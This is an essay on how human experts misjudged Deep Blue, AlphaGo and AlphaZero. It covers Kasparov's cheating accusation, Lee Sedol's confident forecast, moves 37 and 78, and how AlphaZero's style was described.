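After game 3, Kasparov came to the auditorium and suggested that people might have been making Deep Blue's moves. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he said only the world's top players could have found the bishop move. A few weeks later, he wrote in Time that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that the moment might earn IBM's team a Nobel Prize.

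Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, makes it possible to see how the machine arrived at 37.Be4. Like other engines, it searched all its moves to some depth, then one half-move deeper, and so on until its time ran out, and it scored them in hundredths of a pawn:

1. At depth 10 it still preferred to put its queen on b6, with an advantage of 0.55 pawns.
2. At depth 11 the score of the queen move fell to 0.32, because the search now reached some of Kasparov's counterplay.
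3. The bishop move scored 0.37 at the same depth and replaced the queen move as first choice.
4. The time limit stopped the search after 199 seconds, and Deep Blue played the bishop move.

The apparent sense of danger therefore came from one extra half-move of search, and a difference of a twentieth of a pawn decided the move. Schaeffer and Plaat had put the thinking time at roughly 15 minutes, but according to the log the machine barely exceeded its normal three. When Hyatt ran the position through Crafty, his own free program, on an old computer, it also switched from the queen move to the bishop move within half a minute.

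Human ideas had also played a part, but before the game. According to The Conversation, the team had learned from Benjamin that it is sometimes better to line up rooks on a closed file before opening it. They rewrote the code to reflect this. In game 2, Deep Blue put both rooks on the a-file by move 25 and opened the file only on move 36. Kasparov was right to see a grandmaster's thinking in the play, but he was mistaken about when the grandmaster had done it.

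For his ChessBase article *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Albert Silver (2015) checked the position with the leading engines of 2015, and they all chose 36.axb5. His main engine, Komodo 8, found that the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage, provided that White followed it with the same bishop move. One of the article's readers added that most reasonably strong human players would find the bishop move completely natural. Kasparov thought it took a top player, but both saw it as a human sort of move, and it was astonishing because a computer had played it.

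### The resignation

Eight moves later Kasparov resigned. On move 44 Deep Blue had moved its king out of check to the wrong square. Kasparov could then have moved his queen to e3 and played for a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the king cannot escape. Bill Doyle announced the discovery on an internet newsgroup the same day, in a message listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, after he had drunk a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes and admitted that they were right.

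The draw was hard to see. A participant in *Deep Blue – Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a later forum thread, remembers that several people used every computer they had for a whole night to convince everyone else it was there. But Kasparov called it easy once he knew about it, and this was a large part of his case against IBM. He could not see how a machine capable of the bishop move could have missed an easy draw.

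For a human player that reasoning would be quite good. Someone who understands a position well enough to prevent all counterplay will usually also notice that their own king is exposed, since the same experience helps with both. Deep Blue's successes and failures depended on how many moves ahead it needed to look. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that its search was deep enough to find the point of the bishop move but a few half-moves too shallow to find the perpetual check. They also point out that Kasparov missed the draw himself.

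Mig Greengard, Kasparov's aide and later his co-author, told Foo that against a person, Kasparov might have tried the queen move in case his opponent had miscalculated. He assumed the computer had not, because he could not imagine that it would "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game". Before the game Kasparov had taken Deep Blue for an ordinary program, but by the end he overestimated it.

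### The accusation

Kasparov asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations and wrote in Time that he still had not received the complete set. IBM declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue. It published the logs only later, which left plenty of time for the suspicion to become established.

Benjamin defended the team in the comments under Albert Silver's article. He wrote that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match, and that in every case they show the program preferred the move just before playing it. He was still waiting for an apology. One reader objected that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only a live demonstration on the original machine would have been proof. That is true, but other programs unconnected with IBM also choose the suspicious moves. Anyone who edited the logs would also have had to invent the wavering between queen and bishop, which Crafty reproduces.

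Kasparov had a fair complaint about the conditions. IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it paid everyone who ran the match, and it had given him no games by the new machine to study. But Schaeffer and Plaat point out that the sponsorship hadn't bothered him in 1996, when he won.

### How two moves became one story

In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver interviewed Campbell for his book *The Signal and the Noise*. Newspapers and magazines then reported the bug as a revelation, although Hsu had published it ten years earlier. In the process, they confused the random rook move in game 1 with the quiet bishop move in game 2.

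Finley's article shows how this happened. It describes a single move and, because accounts differ, places it either late in game 1 or early in game 2. It quotes Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commentated on the match, calling it "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", and then reports that the move was the result of a bug. But Deep Blue was one move from resigning when the bug occurred, not ahead. Seirawan's description, which he gave to Wired in 2001, fits only game 2, where White had the advantage and shut down Black's counterplay, and Albert Silver's article connects it with that game. Finley also attributes a sentence about Kasparov's belief in "superior intelligence" to Campbell, whereas *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, attributes it to Nate Silver.

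The move that drove Kasparov to accuse IBM was strong, and he recognised it as strong. He was wrong only about how the machine had found it. The merged version makes a better anecdote because in it the move is random and the world champion mistakes it for genius, which would mean that his judgement of chess moves had failed completely.

### Did the bug decide the match?

Nate Silver correctly separates the games. In his account, the random move in game 1 led Kasparov to overestimate Deep Blue, so he resigned game 2 too early and never recovered. Four things must be true for this account to be right, and the evidence for them gets weaker from one to the next.

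1. **The rook move came from a bug.** Hsu and Campbell both say so, and the same fault had already turned up in training. There is no good reason to doubt it.
2. **Kasparov took it for foresight.** Friedel's account from 1997 supports this, and he was there. He also presents it as something that amused the team after a win, and Kasparov does not seem to have mentioned the move in public during the match.
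3. **This belief made him resign game 2.** Campbell calls this his theory and says that only Kasparov could confirm it. Kasparov's answer, which Greengard passed on to Foo, was that the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on his later play.
4. **The resignation cost him the match.** With a draw in game 2 and the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3.

Kasparov may not be the best judge of what affected him, but game 2 alone is enough to explain his resignation. Deep Blue had not taken his bait and had squeezed him for several hours, and the draw was so deep that others needed a night of computer analysis to establish it. Even a player with an accurate opinion of Deep Blue might well have resigned.

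The later games fit the theory even less well. By lunchtime on the day after game 2, Kasparov knew that Deep Blue had made a serious error with its king. This was proof that it didn't see everything, even if he had believed so before. Yet learning of the error did not restore his confidence. He told Time that game 2 had left a scar and kept him from concentrating fully afterwards. By then he was upset about a missed draw and a suspected fraud, neither of which had anything to do with the rook move.

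In a 2002 paper for the journal Artificial Intelligence, the designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu attributed Deep Blue's success to its chess chip, parallel hardware, complex evaluation, database of grandmaster games and a search that extended critical lines. They did not credit the bug. Engineers would be unlikely to do so, but Schaeffer and Plaat, who had no stake in Deep Blue, also considered it much better than in 1996. The bug may have added a little to Kasparov's unease, but the claim that it decided the match is speculation.

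### The knight sacrifice in game 6

Games 3, 4 and 5 were draws in which Kasparov usually stood better, and the match was level before the last game, which he lost in 19 moves. On move 7 he attacked a white knight with a pawn (7...h6), although White could then sacrifice the knight for a pawn on e6 and trap the black king in the centre. Opening manuals already warned against this. The Independent's *Chess* column concluded that Kasparov had forgotten to play a bishop move first, and The Spectator (1997) called the loss a psychological collapse.

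In 2018 Kasparov gave another explanation, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He said he knew the sacrifice was very strong, but expected Deep Blue to retreat its knight, because machines did not give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete gain in sight. He hadn't expected the sacrifice to be in the machine's opening book, the store of prepared moves it played without searching, but it was, and Deep Blue played it at once.

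This explanation came 21 years after the match and makes him look better than forgetfulness would. But if it is accurate, Kasparov lost the deciding game because he underestimated Deep Blue, in the same match in which he is supposed to have overestimated it. In both of his losses, he based his play on a specific prediction about what a computer would do, and those predictions were fairly accurate for most computers of 1997.

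### What a stronger engine makes of the games

Grandmasters in the audience also misread the machine. They laughed at some of its moves and gasped at others, and Nunn recorded many of these judgments in his notes. In *Komodo 8* (2014), and again in the 2015 instalment of the series, Albert Silver compared the judgments with Deep Blue's logs and with the choices of a much stronger engine.

| Move by Deep Blue | Opinion at the time | Later evidence |
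|---|---|---|
| Game 1, 44...Rd1 | Deep foresight, according to Friedel | Random, because of a bug |
| Game 2, 37.Be4 | Too human for a machine | Ahead by 0.05 pawns in the log; Komodo 8 has it in its main line |
| Game 4, 24.b4 | "A very ugly move" | Komodo 8 plays it too |
| Game 4, 26.b5 | Inconsistent and weakening | Komodo 8 prefers a different move |
| Game 5, 11...h5 | Proof of human help, according to Kasparov | Ahead by 0.10 pawns in the log; a leading choice of Komodo 8 |
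| Game 5, 29...Qg6 | Odd and mistaken | Komodo 8 rejects it as well |

The grandmasters' scepticism was right about as often as it was wrong. Nunn wrote of a knight move in game 4 that if White had been human, one would say he had "lost the thread", but Komodo 8 chose the same move. In 1998 Nunn was also convinced that Kasparov had missed a win near the end of that game. Komodo 8 found a defence, and the log shows that Deep Blue had already found it. But Kasparov did miss a win in game 5, according to Komodo 8's analysis, and nobody noticed at the time.

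Komodo 8's evaluations are also imperfect, and some of its choices changed when it searched for longer. But its analysis agrees overall with what Schaeffer and Plaat concluded in 1997. They thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take advantage of it, and that Deep Blue had not yet shown itself to be better than the best human players.

The matches that followed bear them out. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew with the program Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with a version of it in 2003. Kramnik lost to Fritz in 2006, after a blunder. Marsland's 1996 forecast of five to ten years was quite accurate, though it had looked much too cautious when Deep Blue won the next year. It took about that long before computers could be counted on to beat anyone.

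### Kasparov's second opinion

Kasparov revisited the match in *Deep Thinking* (2017), written with Greengard. He was still critical of IBM, but after going through the games again with modern engines, he said he had more respect for the Deep Blue team and a lower opinion of both the machine's play and his own.

Mark Rubery (2024) writes in his newspaper column, *Mark Rubery Chess*, that today's top engines, running on a smartphone, would comfortably beat Deep Blue. They examine far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue did, and Albert Silver credits their strength to two decades of better programming. He adds that Deep Blue made few obvious blunders but many small inaccuracies, each worth a fraction of a pawn, which together are enough for a stronger player to win.

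Kasparov could not have seen most of these inaccuracies during the game because they were smaller than the differences he could judge reliably. A machine at roughly his own level could therefore seem to him, for a few hours, to make no mistakes.

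## AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, 2016: a confident forecast and live misjudgement

A year after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Go players could still give the best programs 25 to 30 stones and win, although the largest handicap is normally nine. A Korean amateur, writing for the teaching site Go Magic, recalls this history to explain why he and his friends did not fear a computer in 2016. Nobody had ever claimed the 40 million Taiwanese dollars offered in 1987 for a program that could beat trainee professionals in even games. In 2008 the program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional, one rank below the top, but it needed nine stones. By 2013 Crazy Stone needed only four to beat the 9-dan Yoshio Ishida.

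The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Many Go players expected it to take much longer. In January 2016, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional without a handicap the previous October. In March, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles. Lee expected to win every game, but he lost four out of five.

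### How AlphaGo worked

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for who stands better. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind got around both problems:

1. A neural network, the policy network, learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs. In positions it had not seen before, it picked the human's move 57% of the time.
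2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the score.
3. A value network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. It trained on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved copy had played against itself.
4. During a game, AlphaGo's search used the policy network to decide which moves to try first. It judged the resulting positions with the value network and by playing out quick simulated games to the end. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had visited most often.

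AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. On the team's Elo scale, the version that ran on many computers was about 1,200 points stronger than Crazy Stone, the best of the others, which is a far bigger jump than one amateur rank a year.

### Ten games against Fan Hui

In October 2015, DeepMind invited Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, to play ten games against AlphaGo in London. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones, which were played at a faster time control. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the games after signing a non-disclosure agreement, had expected Fan to win.

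DeepMind published the moves of the formal games against Fan Hui, and stronger professionals found plenty to criticise. Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan, told SiliconANGLE that AlphaGo had played gently and rather slowly, and did not seem to understand the value of keeping the initiative. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan who later commentated on the match in Seoul, thought its openings as Black were too orthodox and too simple. *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the report by the referee, Manning, calls one of AlphaGo's moves "particularly crass". AlphaGo had given away a large corner in that game and recovered only because Fan then overreached.

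According to Go Magic, professionals rated AlphaGo at about 5 dan and thought it would need a handicap of at least two stones to play Lee evenly. Many top players, including Lee, believed that they were themselves two stones short of perfect play.

### The forecasts

On 22 February Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee's Associated Press report, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, originally said he had called AlphaGo a few levels below him, but this was a translation error and was later corrected to "slightly lower". He said AlphaGo had not had enough time to improve since October, but that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess.

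He was blunter in a Korean interview, which a Go forum member translated shortly before the match. Judging by AlphaGo's games with Fan, he said, he could give it two stones and still win. He expected to win 5–0 and said that even 4–1 would be an upset. He would make mistakes, but he thought AlphaGo was not good enough to win a game by exploiting them. He added that if DeepMind wanted to play him two years later, it would have to offer three million dollars instead of one.

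Three other leading players, Park Junghwan, Ke Jie and Iyama Yuta, also reportedly expected 5–0. Not everyone agreed with them:

| Forecaster | Date (2016) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Schaeffer, who built Chinook | January | Lee wins |
| Hajin Lee, Korean professional | January | 50% for each side |
| Lee Sedol | February | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 |
| Park, Ke and Iyama | Early March | Lee wins 5–0 |
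| 113 voters on a Go forum | Before the match | 71% chose Lee, 20% AlphaGo, 9% neither |
| Lee Sedol | 8 March | Lee wins, but perhaps not 5–0 |
| Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site | 8 March | 65% for AlphaGo |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Early March | 64% for AlphaGo |

Nearly all top professionals were sure that Lee would win. The Go Magic writer remembers every Go player being sure of it, except for Fan Hui and the DeepMind team, but the forum poll and Hajin Lee's estimate show that this is an exaggeration. Users of the two forecasting sites made better predictions than the professionals, although most of them presumably could not have followed a professional game.

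Some people changed their minds when they learned how AlphaGo worked. Hajin Lee told Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that she first thought the challenger must have no idea how strong the top player was, but after hearing more about AlphaGo, she decided that she was the one who had no idea. Lee Sedol became less certain the day before the match, after DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained the algorithm to him. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, he was still confident of winning, but thought the program might have acquired human intuition to some extent. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) quotes him as saying he should be "a little nervous".

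### A sound judgement of an old program

The professionals seem to have judged the October games quite well. Silver and colleagues gave that version of AlphaGo a rating of 3140, on a scale that they tied to Fan's rating of 2908. Go players at the time put Lee at around 3500 on the same scale. With a gap of 360 points, the Elo formula gives AlphaGo an expected score of 11% per game. Lee would then have had a 55% chance of winning the match 5–0 and a 35% chance of winning it 4–1. Against the program that beat Fan Hui, his forecast would have been excellent. (The figure of 3140 is rough, because only the ten games with Fan connect it to human ratings.)

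But Lee wasn't going to play that program, because DeepMind kept training AlphaGo during the five months between the last game in London and the first in Seoul. *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!*, a Go forum discussion between RobertJasiek, pookpooi and Uberdude, covers a graph of the program's progress that DeepMind released after the match. The version that played Lee had reportedly beaten the October version after giving it four stones. Uberdude pointed out that programs may handle handicaps badly, so this may not amount to a four-stone gain against humans. But even a gain half that size would have erased a two-stone lead by March.

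Players underestimated this gain because they assumed that AlphaGo would improve at a human pace. Tilley (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, gave the example of the Japanese champion Cho Chikun, who took six years to get from strong amateur to professional and twelve more to start winning big titles. Tilley argued that AlphaGo had done the easy part and would lose 4–1. Another member objected that people improve more slowly as they near the limits of their brains, and that machines needn't slow down at the same point, but also thought AlphaGo might be stuck at human level for a while because it had learned from human games. A third replied that AlphaGo had already surpassed the amateurs whose games it had learned from.

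Schaeffer was cautious because chess machines that regularly beat grandmasters had needed eight more years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might need another year or two, a much better estimate than a decade but still too long.

The published games could also mislead because a win shows only that the winner was good enough to beat that opponent. AlphaGo won its first formal game against Fan by 2.5 points. Either a slightly better player or a vastly better one could have won by that margin, particularly since AlphaGo's training did not reward larger wins. Manning noticed that AlphaGo was not very aggressive when it wasn't behind. In Manning's report, Hajin Lee says that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan, though she couldn't tell by how much, and suggests that it might become stronger against a stronger opponent. AlphaGo did not adjust to its opponents, but a better one could force it to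 show more of its ability.

This probably mattered less than the five months of training. Fan won two of the fast games, so the October version can't have had an enormous advantage over him. Still, anyone who judged AlphaGo by its games alone was using outdated evidence that set only a lower bound on its strength. DeepMind's behaviour was better evidence, because the company knew how quickly its program was improving and had publicly challenged one of the best players in the world. Its researcher David Silver said in January that the team had a lot of reputation at stake in the match.

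### Game 1

The match began in Seoul on 9 March, with two hours of thinking time for each player and then a minute per move. Lee opened with an unusual sequence, much as Kasparov had chosen openings that he thought computers played badly. Lee was apparently trying to take AlphaGo out of its opening database, but it didn't have one. Redmond, reviewing the first two games for the American Go E-Journal, thought that Lee had ended up in trouble himself because he didn't know the opening well.

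Lee mostly recovered, but AlphaGo then surprised him with move 102. Redmond had expected that move, and he suspected that Lee had missed it because he wasn't treating AlphaGo like a top human player. If so, the bad forecast contributed to Lee's loss. Redmond found nothing original in AlphaGo's play, which he called "just plainly strong".

Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes Hassabis passing his phone around among the Google executives in the VIP room about three hours into the game. The reporter could tell from their smiles that they were pretty sure they were winning, while the experts giving the public commentary were still unsure who was ahead. Half an hour later Lee resigned. "I never thought I would lose," he told reporters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary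 Go player*.

### Move 37

In game 2 AlphaGo played unconventional moves from the start. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, lists several, such as leaving the bottom of the board at move 13, when professionals always extend there first. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press the opponent down towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, against a white stone on the fourth. Go players normally play a shoulder hit one line lower, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath.

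The move surprised Redmond, who was pretty sure that it surprised Lee too. Some professionals may have thought it was bad. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the day of the game, Shenoute mentions comments that the former world number one Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move and called it worthy of a 4- or 5-dan. Shenoute wondered if this was the shoulder hit but didn't know, so the story is only a rumour.

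One of the programmers found a probability of about one in ten thousand for the move in AlphaGo's files. An exhibit by Google Arts & Culture explains this as the chance that a human player would choose it. The number presumably came from the policy network, which in the published version had learned from strong amateurs. If so, it is the network's estimate and doesn't show how often a professional would play the move. It also doesn't measure how good the move is.

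AlphaGo could still find such a move because its search did not rely on the policy network alone. Each possible move's score was its average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus was proportional to the probability the policy network gave the move, grew as the whole search went on, and shrank each time the search tried that move. The search therefore favoured likely moves at first, but as their bonuses shrank, it could try an unlikely one. If that move led to good positions, the search tried it more and more often. Redmond described the shoulder hit as having been on the edge of AlphaGo's search.

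Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but that move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. KataGo, a stronger engine, confirmed that the move was good in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). It would first make one exchange elsewhere and then play the same move. Professionals failed to predict move 37, and some may also have misjudged it once they saw it.

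### Who was ahead in game 2?

Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle of the game. Then Lee played a few slack moves and, "almost before you notice it", AlphaGo had built an advantage. Myungwan Kim, commentating on another stream, saw hardly any mistakes by Lee. Shenoute called this scary because Lee had lost anyway.

Hassabis said at the press conference, which the Future of Life Institute covered, that AlphaGo had been confident from around the middle of the game, while the commentators were much less certain. His own team hadn't been very confident either. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Regan notes that an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, while AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead. He adds that the disagreement was hard to settle because only AlphaGo could check the human opinions.

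### Why a winning program gives points away

Part of the confusion came from AlphaGo making moves that seemed to lose points for nothing. Irpan (2016), who blogged during the match and says he knows nothing about Go, pointed out that such moves make sense for a program that maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin.

Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two candidate moves. One continues a fight, and the other settles the position and lets the opponent have some territory:

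| | Fight on | Settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 80% | 97% |
| Typical score when it wins | +20.5 | +1.5 |
| Typical score when it loses | −10.5 | −2.5 |
| Average score | +14.3 | +1.4 |

AlphaGo gives up 13 points on average by settling, which a professional would call slack. But settling cuts its risk of losing from 20% to 3%, and in AlphaGo's training a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by fifty. Human players also play safe when they are ahead, but they usually can't judge the odds well enough to give up so many points.

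Commentators judge a position mainly by counting points, so a program that gives up points to make its win safer seems to them to be losing ground. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, who writes about games, that the engines before KataGo reported only their chances of winning. KataGo also estimates the score, and players found it much more useful for learning.

The Go Magic writer repeats the common misunderstanding that AlphaGo's makers programmed it to win by only a tiny margin, and recalls that it therefore toyed with Lee, building a large lead and then letting him catch up. AlphaGo's training did not reward small wins over large ones. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, every game of the match ended in resignation, so none had a final margin.

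The explanation applies only when a player is ahead. In a level position, losing points for nothing usually lowers the chance of winning. An observer who can't judge the position can't tell whether a strong program that makes a slack-looking move is well ahead or has blundered. Those who had assumed in games 1 and 2 that such a move was a mistake soon had a chance to make the opposite error, taking a real mistake for a good move.

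### Move 78

In game 3, Lee went back to his own style and started a complicated fight, but AlphaGo won again and took the match. In game 4, on 13 March, he took territory early and let AlphaGo build up a large area of influence, intending to invade it later. Redmond told Garlock, his co-commentator, that Lee had been trying this since game 2.

This time the invasion worked. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that commentators thought Lee's move 78 was brilliant and AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. AlphaGo's play then deteriorated, and it resigned after move 180. Lee told reporters he would not trade the win for anything in the world (Fortune, 2016).

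Google DeepMind gives move 78 the same probability as move 37, one in ten thousand, which may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for it. When AlphaGo chose its own next move, it could use the whole search, so even a very unlikely candidate could be examined. Lee's possible replies were deeper in the tree, where each position received only part of the search, so AlphaGo had probably spent little or no time on this one.

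A member of the Go forum, posting as CutFirstThinkLater, had foreseen this a week earlier. Lee had told his Korean interviewer that top professionals' games contain "twists" and "shakes" that nobody can quantify and that AlphaGo had no feeling for. Others complained that this was vague, but CutFirstThinkLater worked out what it might mean. AlphaGo picked its candidate moves largely by imitating people, so it might miss unusual but brilliant moves, which Lee was especially good at finding. Lee had correctly identified a weakness, although his forecast for the match was badly wrong.

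AlphaGo's strange moves after the mistake probably came from the same rule as its slack moves in earlier games. When every sensible move almost certainly loses, the program picks whatever seems to have the best remaining chance. If a sensible move wins in 5% of the search's continuations, and a crude threat wins in 10% because the simulated opponent sometimes fails to answer it, AlphaGo will play the threat. A professional answers it immediately, and AlphaGo is worse off. The quick simulated games made this more likely, because the simple policy that played them chose the same move as strong amateurs only 24% of the time.

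### The opposite mistake

As Lee's defeats mounted, some observers went too far in the other direction. While game 3 was still being played, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an essay on Facebook, which the Future of Life Institute republished as Yudkowsky (2016), *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He thought that Lee was probably "far outclassed" and that, for all anyone knew, AlphaGo could have won even with a one-stone handicap. He suggested that the professionals had misread the board when they saw even games that slipped away late, and that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily from early on.

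He then argued that observers should stop looking for AlphaGo's mistakes. If they thought the best move was X and AlphaGo played Y, they should conclude that they had misjudged X or Y. He wrote, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He compared someone who thinks they have spotted an error to someone who sees an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

The next day, AlphaGo made a mistake that professionals could see. A spectator who followed Yudkowsky's advice at move 79 would have looked for hidden strength in a blunder, as Kasparov's team had done with Deep Blue's random rook move. Yudkowsky admitted that he was surprised and wrote in an added note that the game had at least partly invalidated his essay. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand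 but a few really were stupid. He also suggested that the range of strength at which a machine is partly superhuman but still beatable might be wider than he had thought.

His advice depends on knowing that the program is much stronger in every kind of position that matters. He still thought it was right for chess engines, which had been well ahead of people for years. For AlphaGo, the evidence was two finished games and part of a third.

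However, the loss didn't refute his claim that Lee was outclassed. RobertJasiek argued on the forum that a program much stronger than the top professionals would not have lost a single game. By the Elo formula, a player who is 500 points stronger still loses at least one game in five about a quarter of the time. With a lead of 1,000 points, as DeepMind's graph seemed to suggest, the chance is below 2%. So game 4 is weak evidence against a lead of 500 points and fairly strong evidence against 1,000. These estimates assume that each game is an independent test of overall strength, but Lee may have found a particular kind of position that AlphaGo handled badly.

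Yudkowsky had made a better prediction during game 1. He tweeted that he would be most surprised by a close match, in which either player won only three games. DeepMind had fixed the date instead of waiting until its program was just good enough, so it would have been a coincidence if the two sides had been almost equal.

By game 5, on 15 March, commentators had become more careful. AlphaGo made an odd move early on, and Hassabis wrote that the move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. Redmond thought it resembled the error in game 4. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, and Redmond couldn't say at what point it had been ahead or behind.

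Ke Jie had reportedly expected Lee to win every game. After Lee's defeat, he wrote on social media that AlphaGo "can't defeat me", according to The World of Chinese. He too was comparing himself with a version whose games he had already seen. DeepMind had improved AlphaGo again by the time he played it in May 2017, and he lost all three games.

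## AlphaZero: explaining a stronger player's moves after the fact

Lee Sedol changed his mind about AlphaGo because of move 37, which professionals hadn't foreseen but could study afterwards. Explaining a move should be easier than predicting it, because the observer knows which move to look at and has plenty of time. Chess players got an unusual chance to try explaining a stronger player's moves in December 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero. The program had trained without any human games, so its moves might not rest on ideas people already had.

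### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong amateurs, whereas AlphaZero began with only the rules. Its neural network took a position and produced a probability for each possible move, plus an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it trained:

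1. The network started with random settings, so AlphaZero's first games against itself were random too.
2. In each position, AlphaZero searched ahead and visited the moves that looked promising to the network more often than the others.
3. It chose its move according to the number of visits, and continued in this way until the game ended.
4. Training then adjusted the network, so that its probabilities came closer to the choices of the search and its estimates came closer to the actual results.
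5. The adjusted network guided the next games.

Because the search looked ahead, its choices were usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learned from those choices, and a better network improved the search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. This is less startling given that 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

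AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Many people had doubted that its method would work in chess. ChessBase recalls the question of whether AlphaZero would be very smart but get "smashed by the number-crunching engines of today", and Silver and colleagues mention a widely held belief that Stockfish's kind of search was inherently better for chess. The doubters had underestimated how much good evaluation could make up for slow calculation.

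### Two matches against Stockfish

The conditions of the first match were open to objection. Stockfish had a fixed one minute for every move, so it couldn't save time on easy decisions for hard ones. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined so that it wouldn't have to search them again. It examined 70 million positions a second, or about four billion a minute, far more than would fit. The version used had won the 2016 computer championship but was no longer the latest.

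Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a second match, with more normal thinking times and the same number of processor cores for Stockfish as in the championship:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
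| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero's lead was about half as large in the second match. The first match may have overstated its strength, although longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws, which shrink the lead. DeepMind played further matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won them all. The two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so their hardware could not be exactly equal. But after 2018 it was hard to argue that AlphaZero had won only because of the match conditions.

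### "Alien" and "much like my own"

Hassabis told a conference in 2017 that AlphaZero played neither like a human nor like other engines but "in a third, almost alien, way", a remark quoted in a New Atlantis essay on computer chess. In 2018, Kasparov said he was pleased that AlphaZero had a dynamic style "much like my own". The grandmaster Matthew Sadler compared its games to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past" and saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master who wrote *Game Changer* with him, was fascinated by how much AlphaZero's analysis differed from that of top engines and even top grandmasters.

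People have described other engines in similar terms. Pete Cilento, an editor at Chess.com, told The New Atlantis that Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, was "more intuitive and hazy" than Stockfish and played superhuman chess in a human way. People have compared Houdini, an engine with an aggressive style, to the Romantic players of the 19th century, who readily gave up pieces for an attack.

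These people called AlphaZero alien or human depending on what they compared it with. A program that attacks the enemy king for twenty moves looks human to someone used to Stockfish, but many of AlphaZero's individual moves look strange to someone who knows how grandmasters normally play.

Most readers also saw an unusual selection of the games. DeepMind published 210 of the games against Stockfish, and Sadler picked a top twenty for people with less time. In the main match, 839 of the 1,000 games were draws, so anyone who watched only the most brilliant wins would have had an exaggerated idea of AlphaZero's style. Sadler and Regan had analysed thousands of its games, so their descriptions are more reliable than a judgement based on one move, like Kasparov's about Deep Blue.

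A description of style is most useful if it names something that another person could count:

| Description | Engine | What someone could count |
|---|---|---|
| "Dynamic" | AlphaZero | Moves available to its own pieces and to the opponent's |
| Places less value on material | AlphaZero | Pawns and pieces it gives up, and how long it takes to win them back |
| "Human-like" search | AlphaZero | Positions it examines per move |
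| "Consistent purpose" | AlphaZero | How often it carries out the plan it had several moves earlier |
| Romantic | Houdini | Sacrifices per game |
| "Alien" | AlphaZero | How rarely strong players would choose its moves |
| "Intuitive and hazy" | Leela | Nothing obvious |

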